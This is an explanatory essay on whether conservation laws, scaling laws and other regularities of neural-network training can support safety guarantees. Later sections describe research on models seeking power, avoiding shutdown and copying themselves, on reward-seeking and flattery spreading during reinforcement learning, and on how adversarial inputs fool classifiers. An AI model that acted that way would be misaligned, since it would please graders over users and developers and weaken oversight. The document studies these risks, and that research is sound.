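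Some symmetries are not continuous. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights. The swap changes one set of parameters into another with no intermediate steps, and it does not produce a conserved quantity.

A linear network has more conservation laws than a ReLU network. If f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V are matrices, every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV stays constant. Researchers call this layer balance, and it reduces to u² − v² when each matrix is a single number. Marcotte and colleagues found a way to count all of a network's independent laws, and confirmed that the known lists are complete for several linear and ReLU designs. A two-layer ReLU network has one law for each hidden neuron. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 outputs, it has two million weights but only 1,000 laws,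 so the laws barely constrain training. Many developers use momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier ones. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives laws for this kind of training that can also involve the speed of the parameters and the time elapsed.

Zhao and colleagues had left open whether every conserved quantity comes from a symmetry. In September, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that independent conservation laws always yield independent symmetries of the loss, but that the reverse is false. In their example, a network with 2-by-2 matrices U and V has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conservation laws. The extra symmetry rotates both matrices together. It has no matching conserved quantity because such a quantity would have to increase throughout the rotation, yet a full turn returns the parameters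 to their starting values.

### How well the laws hold in real training

Kunin and colleagues also worked out how the conserved quantities drift when training uses finite steps and weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. For example, weight decay of strength λ should make the sum of the weights before a softmax shrink as e^(−λt). Their formulas almost perfectly matched measurements from training VGG-16, an image-recognition network. In one version of the network, the formulas cover 12,751 combinations of parameters.

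Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps without weight decay. Its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, multiply a "query" matrix Q by a "key" matrix K, so QᵀQ − KᵀK should stay constant. Such differences mostly drifted less than the corresponding sums, which no conservation law covers. For another pair of matrices, however, this was true in two of the six layers only for the first 5,000 steps.

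In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) call conclusions about real training that rely on conservation laws "questionable". Developers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate never settles at zero. Ziyin and colleagues showed that this noise and the finite step size together act like an extra term in the loss, which breaks nearly every continuous symmetry. Without weight decay, the weights drift until the gradients in every layer have the same average squared size. In f(x) = uvx the two gradients are gv and gu, so they match only when u² = v². If ηg is typically 0.01, u² − v² halves about every 7,000 steps, and the difference between the starts (2, 0) and (1, 1) gradually disappears. Their criticism is fair for long, noisy runs but too harsh for short runs with a small learning rate, where the drift is slow and predictable.

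A high learning rate breaks the conservation laws even without noise. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η, and networks commonly train right at this limit, with their parameters bouncing back and forth. For the loss ½(uv − 1)², the curvature at a solution is u² + v², so it is too high if u and v differ greatly in size. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) showed that the bouncing pushes u² − v² towards zero until the curvature is low enough, after which u² − v² stops changing. With η = 0.9, it can end no higher than 0.97. In three simulated runs with learning rates of 0.90 to 0.96, the final value equalled the limit for that run.

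### Why these laws do not constrain behaviour

Even if training obeyed the laws exactly, they would not show that a network is safe. The argument combines results from Marcotte and colleagues with results from Nguyen and Montúfar:

1. Suppose a quantity C stays constant under gradient flow on every dataset. It then stays constant when the dataset is a single example, whichever example that is.
2. C can stay constant only if the parameters move at right angles to its gradient, the direction in which C rises fastest. The gradient of C is therefore perpendicular to the loss gradient of every example.
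3. Someone who moves the parameters along the gradient of C changes C without changing the loss on any example.
4. With the usual losses, two different predictions have different losses for at least one possible label. If the loss stays the same for every input and every label, so does every prediction.
5. Networks with different values of C can therefore compute the same function. If one of them behaves safely, so do the others, and the value of C by itself cannot separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour.

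A conserved quantity can rule out some behaviour if the starting point is known. In a ReLU network with one output, let *a* be a neuron's outgoing weight. Under gradient flow, *a*² minus the sum of squares of the neuron's incoming weights stays constant. If this difference is 4, *a*² can never fall below 4, so *a* can never reach zero or change sign. If every neuron starts with a positive *a* and a positive difference, and the network adds no constant to its output, the output can never become negative, whatever the data. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino proved in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) that such barriers can make the best solution unreachable from some starting points.

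This is a worst-case guarantee about behaviour, but it depends on the starting sign of *a* as well as the difference, which is also 4 for a neuron whose *a* is negative. A large enough step can also carry *a* across zero. This barrier disappears in networks with two or more outputs, such as language models, which have tens of thousands. The outgoing weights then form a vector, which can turn to the opposite direction without shrinking to zero.

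Conserved quantities can also influence which solution training reaches. In an earlier example, f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the two inputs were equal in all the training data, and every network with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 fitted it. Let θ₁ = u₁v₁ and θ₂ = u₂v₂, with v₁ and v₂ both starting at zero. If u₁ starts at 2 and u₂ at 1, the conserved quantities u₁² − v₁² and u₂² − v₂² are 4 and 1. Gradient flow then makes θ₁ and θ₂ grow in a ratio of 4 to 1, and they end at 2.4 and 0.6. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 1, θ₁ and θ₂ both end at 1.5. Both networks output zero for every input before training and fit the training data afterwards, but when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 2.4 and the second 1.5.

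Conserved quantities could therefore help a developer predict how a network will behave on new inputs, if the developer also knows its starting parameters and training data. They would not help an inspector who sees only the finished network, because its owner could rescale each u and v to give the conserved quantities any values.

### Laws that hold only for certain data

The argument does not cover quantities that stay constant only on some datasets. If the same network has plain parameters θ₁ and θ₂ instead of products, and x₁ = x₂ in every training example, each step changes both parameters by the same amount, so θ₁ − θ₂ stays constant. This law holds with finite steps and random batches, and it determines the network's outputs on new inputs. A network that starts at (0, 0) must end at (1.5, 1.5). But a single training example with x₁ ≠ x₂ can make θ₁ − θ₂ change.

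Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, investigated whether symmetrical data produces such laws more generally. In one of their examples, a linear network with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ trains on data in which each example appears three times, with its inputs rotated into every cyclic order and the same target each time. If the loss is the squared error, the ratio

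(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

stays constant. Different weights always give a different function here, so the law is about behaviour. If the weights start at (3, 1, 0), the first remains the largest and the third the smallest throughout gradient flow, so the first input always counts for more than the third. The guarantee weakens as training succeeds, though, because the three weights get closer and closer together.

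Whether a finite symmetry in the data adds new laws also depends on the loss. Gallev and colleagues proved that it adds none, except from rare starting points, for many losses other than the squared error, including the logistic loss common in classification. Their theorem does not cover the usual loss for language models, but ordinary text has no exact symmetry like that of the rotated examples anyway.

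### One-way quantities

The loss is the most familiar one-way quantity. Under gradient flow it changes at a rate of −|∇L|², so it never increases. Unlike u² − v², it depends on what the network does, and it gives a crude worst-case bound on the training data. If the average loss over 1,000 examples is 0.001 and no loss is negative, then no single example has a loss above 1, but this bound does not extend to any other input.

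Finite steps can also make the loss rise. For the one-parameter loss (2θ − 6)², a learning rate of 0.3 takes θ from 1 to 5.8 and the loss from 16 to about 31. With random batches, a step that improves the network on one batch can make it worse on another. Changing the objective removes the guarantee for the old loss. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and later trains it on something else, the loss on refusals can rise, and the model may stop refusing.

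Finite steps also create a one-way quantity. Multiplying the weights before batch normalization by a positive number does not change the network's output, so the loss gradient is at right angles to those weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, each gradient step therefore lengthens the weight vector. Kunin and colleagues observed this growth in VGG-16 when they trained it without weight decay. But this length does not affect the network's output, so its growth is no more informative about safety than a conserved quantity.

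Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, looks for a one-way quantity in a whole population of networks, the ones that training could produce from different random starts and data orders. Its free energy is

F = average loss − T × H,

where T is the strength of the noise in training and H is the entropy of the population, a measure of how widely its parameters spread. If T and the objective are both fixed and the noise has a simple bell-shaped form, F can only fall. The total fall equals what Okanohara calls entropy production, the population's average squared speed added up over the run. Unlike entropy production in physics, it does not measure heat.

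This leads to a speed limit. If every network in the population has to move a distance d in time t, total entropy production is lowest when they all move at a steady speed of d/t. That minimum is d²/t, so halving the time doubles it. Learning-rate schedules and curricula, which change the order or difficulty of the training data, act as outside forces. The fall in free energy then no longer has to equal the entropy production, but the speed limit still holds.

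Okanohara accepts that entropy production does not restrict which networks training can end at. Free energy does not identify the safe ones either. In the example where every network with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 fits the data, a population centred on (1.5, 1.5) has the same free energy as one with the same spread centred on (10, −7). For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, networks in the first population output about 1.5 and those in the second about 10.

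The free energy in singular learning theory, the subject of Hoogland's talk, serves a different purpose. It compares regions of parameter space for an idealized Bayesian learner, which considers every possible network and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. For n training examples, the free energy of a region is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters must be set to get close to it. The volume of parameter settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. If the best solution is a single point in two dimensions, λ is typically 1. For the loss (uv − 3)², the solutions form a curve, so λ is only ½. The symmetry that keeps u² − v² constant also makes good solutions easier to find.

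Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The learner favours the first region until it has about 43,000 examples, then switches to the second. Hoogland compares this to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. The free energy does not have to fall steadily during a training run, so it is not a one-way quantity as entropy is. Hoogland acknowledges that real training only approximates the Bayesian learner. A network could change its internal structure, and its behaviour on new inputs, while its loss fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The theory's most plausible use for safety is to predict such switches, so that developers know when to repeat the safety tests.

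## Scaling laws and other regularities as candidate laws

Engineers relied on Boyle's law for gases and Hooke's law for springs long before physicists could derive either from the behaviour of atoms. Neural networks also show regularities that researchers have measured but mostly can't yet derive. The best known are neural scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Unlike the conserved quantities of gradient flow, a measured regularity might separate safe from unsafe behaviour, if researchers measure the right quantity.

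### What made Boyle's and Hooke's laws usable

In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air trapped with mercury in a bent glass tube. The air started at a pressure of 29⅛ inches of mercury. If pressure times volume stays constant, squeezing the air to a quarter of its volume should raise the pressure to 116½ inches. Boyle measured 117 9/16 inches, a difference of less than 1%. In 1678 Robert Hooke published the law that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch, F = kx.

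Both laws had a stable form. Pressure times volume stays nearly constant for air, hydrogen and many other gases, and stretch is proportional to force in springs of every size. Anyone could measure the constants. If a weight of 10 newtons stretches a spring by 2 centimetres, k is 5 newtons per centimetre, and 30 newtons will stretch it by 6 centimetres. Experiments also showed where the laws stop working. Carbon dioxide at room temperature turns to liquid at about 57 atmospheres, and the structural steel described earlier no longer springs back fully once stretched by more than about 0.13%.

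Simon and colleagues cite both laws, along with Kepler's and Ohm's, as regularities that scientists found first and explained later. Regularities in neural networks can also reasonably be judged by whether they have a stable form, measurable constants and a known range over which they hold.

### The scaling law for loss

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A common form of the scaling law is

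L = E + A/C^α,

where C is the amount of computation in training, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to trial runs. E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A/C^α, is the reducible loss.

Suppose α is 0.05, E is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.2, so the reducible loss is 0.5. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11% that brings the total loss to 2.15. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times.

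In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the version that made these laws famous. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and α for computation was about 0.05. Developers could use the results to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

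In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 for a tenfold increase in computation. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text and beat Gopher on most tasks. Hoffmann's team thought their result differed from Kaplan's because of how Kaplan's team had scheduled the learning rate. Tomer Porian and colleagues later traced the difference to other causes, including how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in a network's last layer.

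The two teams also used different curves. Kaplan's had no E, so its α of 0.05 applied to the whole loss. Hoffmann's had an E of 1.69, and its constants imply an α of about 0.15 for computation, so ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. If both curves start at a loss of 2.2, a million times more computation lowers the loss to 1.10 on Kaplan's curve and about 1.75 on Hoffmann's. The correction kept the power law but changed the constants and the advice to developers.

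The law has no accepted derivation. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict the exponent in realistic settings, and that it may depend on the network's design and training method as well as the data. One family of explanations assumes that the task contains power laws. In one version, a network learns many small skills, starting with the most common, and the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). The loss from all the skills beyond the nth is then proportional to 1/n^α.

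Developers can measure a scaling law's constants on small models, and the law often predicts the loss of a larger model in the same family well. But the loss is an average, so rare dangerous answers can have almost no effect on it. If the loss on one request in a million changes by 10, which is enough to turn a refusal into a dangerous answer, the average changes by only 0.00001.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

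The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. For a loss of ½aθ², the curvature is a and the slope is aθ, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ bounces back and forth across zero in shrinking steps, while at a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1 and the bounces grow. The boundary is a curvature of 20, which is the 2/η limit from the previous section.

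In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small photographs, using the whole dataset at every step. In all three, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, a condition called the edge of stability. According to a later explanation that Simon and colleagues describe, once the parameters start to bounce, variation in the curvature pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness initially rises in realistic networks.

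This does well as a law on form and constants, since the 2 comes from theory rather than fitting. It holds most clearly when each training step uses the whole dataset, but developers of large models use small random batches. The limit, like the exponents in µP, is the same whatever a network learns to do, so it has no direct bearing on safety.

### The learning rate as a temperature

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes several laws based on a simplified picture of the loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Training moves the parameters slowly down the river, which lowers the loss, while random noise in the slope makes them bounce between the valley's sides, which adds to the loss.

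Let x be the distance from the river and ½ax² the extra loss. Each step replaces x with x − η(ax + noise), where the noise has standard deviation s. After many steps, the spread of x settles down. Its variance σ² must then satisfy

σ² = (1 − ηa)²σ² + η²s².

If ηa is small, the solution is σ² ≈ ηs²/(2a), and the average extra loss, ½aσ², is about ηs²/4. The curvature a cancels, so steep and gentle valleys add the same amount. The learning rate therefore acts like the temperature of a vibrating spring, whose average potential energy is ½kT however stiff it is.

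The team tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 10,000 steps and lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000, to a different final value in each run. For the higher final values, the loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate.

Lowering the final rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 should reduce the loss from 3.178 to 3.156. Below about 0.00005, the loss rose again. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rate falling too fast for the bouncing to settle, much as metal that cools too quickly does not reach equilibrium.

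They also found that the final loss depends largely on two bulk quantities, the final learning rate and the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For example, 2,000 steps at 0.0006 and 1,000 steps at 0.0012 add the same amount to the sum. When the team trained models at three different rates and plotted the loss against this sum, the three curves roughly coincided.

These results resemble an early gas law more than most work on neural networks does, but they come from a small model early in its training, and the derivation ignores momentum and weight decay. The extra loss also depends on the noise, so the learning rate alone is not quite a temperature. In this model, doubling the batch size halves s², which has the same effect on the extra loss as halving the learning rate. The theory is useful for choosing a learning-rate schedule, but it doesn't predict what the model will do at a given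 loss.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think such regularities are the beginnings of a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would explain how data and the training method move a network's parameters, as mechanics explains how forces move objects. They want it to start from first principles and make predictions that simple experiments can check. They also want it to be "humble", meaning that it should come with stated limits on where it applies, as physical laws do.

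Part of their evidence is that different networks often end up alike. In one experiment they cite, image generators with different internal designs produced almost identical pictures when started from the same random noise. If a behaviour depends mainly on the data rather than the design, a law about it could hold whatever the small-scale details are. But how similar networks' internal workings appear depends on how researchers compare them, and nobody knows how widely the similarity extends.

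Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without success, but they reply that there is now far more to measure and that other sciences took decades too. Large language models may be too complicated for any complete theory, but theories of small parts, such as µP, are already useful. Simon and colleagues agree with critics that the field also needs a theory of data.

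Some sceptics expect AI to work out how it functions before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that breakthroughs will probably come from scientists working with AI, and that people need a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The second point is stronger, because an inspector would have to understand the theory even if AI found it. AI may well find it, having become much better at research mathematics since their paper was written in April 2026.

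The most important objection for safety is that a theory of training is too far removed from a model's capabilities and goals. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. Their preference for average-case predictions over worst-case bounds is less of a problem, because structural engineers also start from averages and turn them into a probability of failure by measuring how much loads and strengths vary. A theory that predicted the average of some harmful behaviour and how much it varies could support a similar estimate, as long as the inputs came from the distribution the theory described.

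### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to predict harmful behaviour from a small test. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may receive billions a day.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer another. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test query and examine how it rises among the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by about the same fraction.

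In this invented example, the fraction is two-thirds:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | −ln Q | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 | Forecast |

A tester who tries 1,000 queries would probably see no dangerous answers, yet could forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will draw one about once in 60 attempts. The formula for this forecast comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that also includes Weibull's formula for brittle materials. Just as a larger piece of glass is likely to contain a longer crack, a larger deployment is likely to include a more dangerous query.

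To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

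Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of just the ten most dangerous.

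In a more realistic test, the team sampled many answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When no tested prompt had made the model favour the bad option, the team's forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the simpler method. That is a small advantage, and answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

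Small risks can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, using samples of 1,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

This regularity passes the three tests better than any other that concerns harmful behaviour. Its form held for several behaviours, and a developer can measure its constants for each new model, as an engineer measures the strength of each new kind of plate. But it has been tested over a limited range. The forecasts covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six. Jones and colleagues think this would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a regularity can fail outside the range where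 it was tested, as Boyle's law does when a gas begins to condense. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that users do not adapt to the model's answers.

### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

A forecast for one finished model may not apply to the next. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research explained that it was giving tests of current models a lower priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now looks for trends in how training shapes behaviour.

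It mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The Price equation, which biologists use to calculate the effect of natural selection on a trait, also applies here. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. These earn an average reward of 0.7 and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers becomes 0.2 × 0.7/0.54, or about 26%. The rise equals the covariance between flattery and reward, 0.032, divided by the average reward. Flattery can spread this way even if it only accompanied whatever caused the higher scores.

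*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a language model as it trained on school mathematics problems. The equation's predictions closely matched the changes in these patterns. The correlation between a pattern and the reward at the start of training indicated whether the pattern would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much, because the correlation changed during training.

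The general form of the Price equation is true by definition, so it resembles a balance law. It does not by itself determine where training will end. To predict that, researchers would also need something like a constitutive law that describes how the correlation between trait and reward changes over a training run.

In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one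 kind gets only 100 steps of reinforcement, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could get 10,000.

That habit, called reward-seeking, worries safety researchers because a model that acts mainly to please its grader may misbehave when it predicts that the grader will approve or not notice. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion and adds a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail, and the boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

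Some evidence comes from a real model, OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

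The two results may be compatible, since the models and their training differed. But they show that no one yet knows the range of conditions under which the trend holds. A developer cannot yet look up how much training it takes, or how varied that training must be, before reward-seeking appears.

Other regularities in reinforcement learning concern performance. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one component of the change in the weights accounts for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that this component grows nearly linearly. Extrapolating from an early part of the run sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. However, a harmful trait could depend on the part of the change that the extrapolation leaves out.

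### The record of capability forecasts

Developers whose safety frameworks contain capability thresholds want to know when a model will cross one. The record of such forecasts is poor. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

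Todd expected more progress than most. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This does not refute the scaling law for loss, because most of these forecasts rested on judgement and concerned abilities. But it shows that a smooth law for one quantity may be of little use in predicting another. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95%. A steady fall in the error rate can therefore raise a score from near zero to near 100%, and a small mistake in forecasting the error rate can lead to a large one in forecasting the score.

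Most of the errors were also underestimates of progress, which are dangerous because they lead developers to prepare safeguards too late. Correcting for past underestimates would help only if the bias lasted, and the company leaders' forecasts already overestimated progress. Forecasting less far ahead is safer. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts with data from a model already in use, which shortens the extrapolation and makes a change in the queries easier to notice. Frequent capability tests during training also shorten the extrapolation, although a developer who relies on them may discover a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it.

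## Adversarial inputs: when the load is chosen by an opponent

An adversarial input is an input chosen by a person or a search program to make a system fail. The previous section's forecasts of rare failures assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker's queries come from a different distribution, and this is one of the main objections to engineering-style guarantees for AI.

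### Typical loads and chosen loads

Engineers can settle for showing that a load drawn from some distribution causes failure with probability at most p, because wind and traffic are not chosen to make a structure fail. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that cause failure. If such an input exists and the attacker can find it, the chance of failure under attack can be close to 1, however small p is.

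In some structures, an opponent gains little by choosing the load. The steel beam described earlier carries 120 kN spread evenly over 6 metres, which produces a bending moment of 90 kN·m. An opponent could at most double the moment, to 120 × 6/4 = 180 kN·m, by putting the whole load in the middle. The steel begins to yield at 153 kN·m, so this beam would not be safe, but a somewhat stronger beam would be. An ordinary safety factor is enough when the worst bending moment an opponent can cause is only a small multiple of the typical one.

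### A classifier with 10,000 inputs

For a neural network, that multiple can be far larger. The simplest case is a linear classifier that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if negative. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 50.

If random noise moves every pixel up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel with a weight of +1 by ε and brighten every pixel with a weight of −1 by ε. Every change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 10,000ε.

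With ε = 0.01, which is hard to see, the noise moves the score by about 1, while the attacker moves it by 100 and changes the classification from cat to dog. The chance that the noise would change the classification is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴⁰. Measured by the reliability index, the picture is 50 standard deviations from failure, compared with a target of 3.8 for ordinary buildings. Yet the attacker can cause that failure with an ε only slightly above 0.005.

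Even partial knowledge of the weights helps an attacker. One who guesses each weight's sign correctly 55% of the time can move the score by about 1,000ε, ten times as much as random noise does. Like Maxwell's demon, the attacker uses information about details that a bulk description leaves out.

In a real network, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel takes the place of the weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this slope to alter images of handwritten digits in ways that left them readable to people. One network that normally made few mistakes got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong.

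### Why averaging gives no protection

In steam, the molecules' random deviations mostly cancel, so the total deviation grows only as √n. An attacker can make every pixel's deviation point the same way, so the total grows as n. That is √n times what chance would produce, or 100 times for 10,000 pixels and 1,000 times for a million. Adding pixels therefore makes this classifier easier to attack, even though adding molecules makes a boiler's pressure more predictable. Someone attacking the boiler would have to steer some 10²⁶ molecules, whereas someone who submits a picture sets every pixel directly.

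Averaging over several networks does not help much, because the same altered image often fools networks with different designs and training data. Training on random noise does not help much either. When Goodfellow and his co-authors made each pixel randomly lighter or darker during training, the network still got 86.2% of the attacker's digits wrong. With adversarial training, which uses the attacker's images, the error rate was 17.9%. But such a result covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, and stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had done well in tests.

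### From random errors to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related the two kinds of failure. They measured the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. If a linear classifier makes errors at a rate μ when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every number, its nearest error lies at a distance of

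d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers, the noise typically has a length of 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

Several image-recognition networks came close to matching this formula. In one case, adding noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a panda photograph made a network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and a search found one at 0.189.

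A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to every classifier whatever its internal design, much like Carnot's limit for engines. If the error rate in noise is at least μ, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Lowering the average error rate does little to raise this limit. With σ = 0.1, cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.48. Raising it to 5.54 would require an error rate below 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰.

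However, linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, contrary to what Goodfellow's team had assumed. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), found no universally accepted explanation. The isoperimetric theorem does not depend on which explanation is correct, because it assumes nothing about the network.

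### Randomized smoothing

The best counterexample to the objection is a method called randomized smoothing, which gives a guarantee against every attack below a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact form of the guarantee. The method makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change to the input shorter than

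R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that give the same answer with probability p. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attack. For this classifier, a change of length d reduces the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z. In the example, a change of length 1 reduces it from 99% to 63%, so the original answer is still the most likely. A change of length 1.2 reduces it to 47%, so another answer can be more likely.

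Averaging works here because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture, so the attacker can only shift the centre of the cloud of noisy copies.

This is a fully macroscopic guarantee because it needs only one measured quantity, p, and a law that applies to any classifier, whatever its internal workings. The guarantee holds for every change shorter than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

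The radius is small, though. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would alter each value by less than one level.

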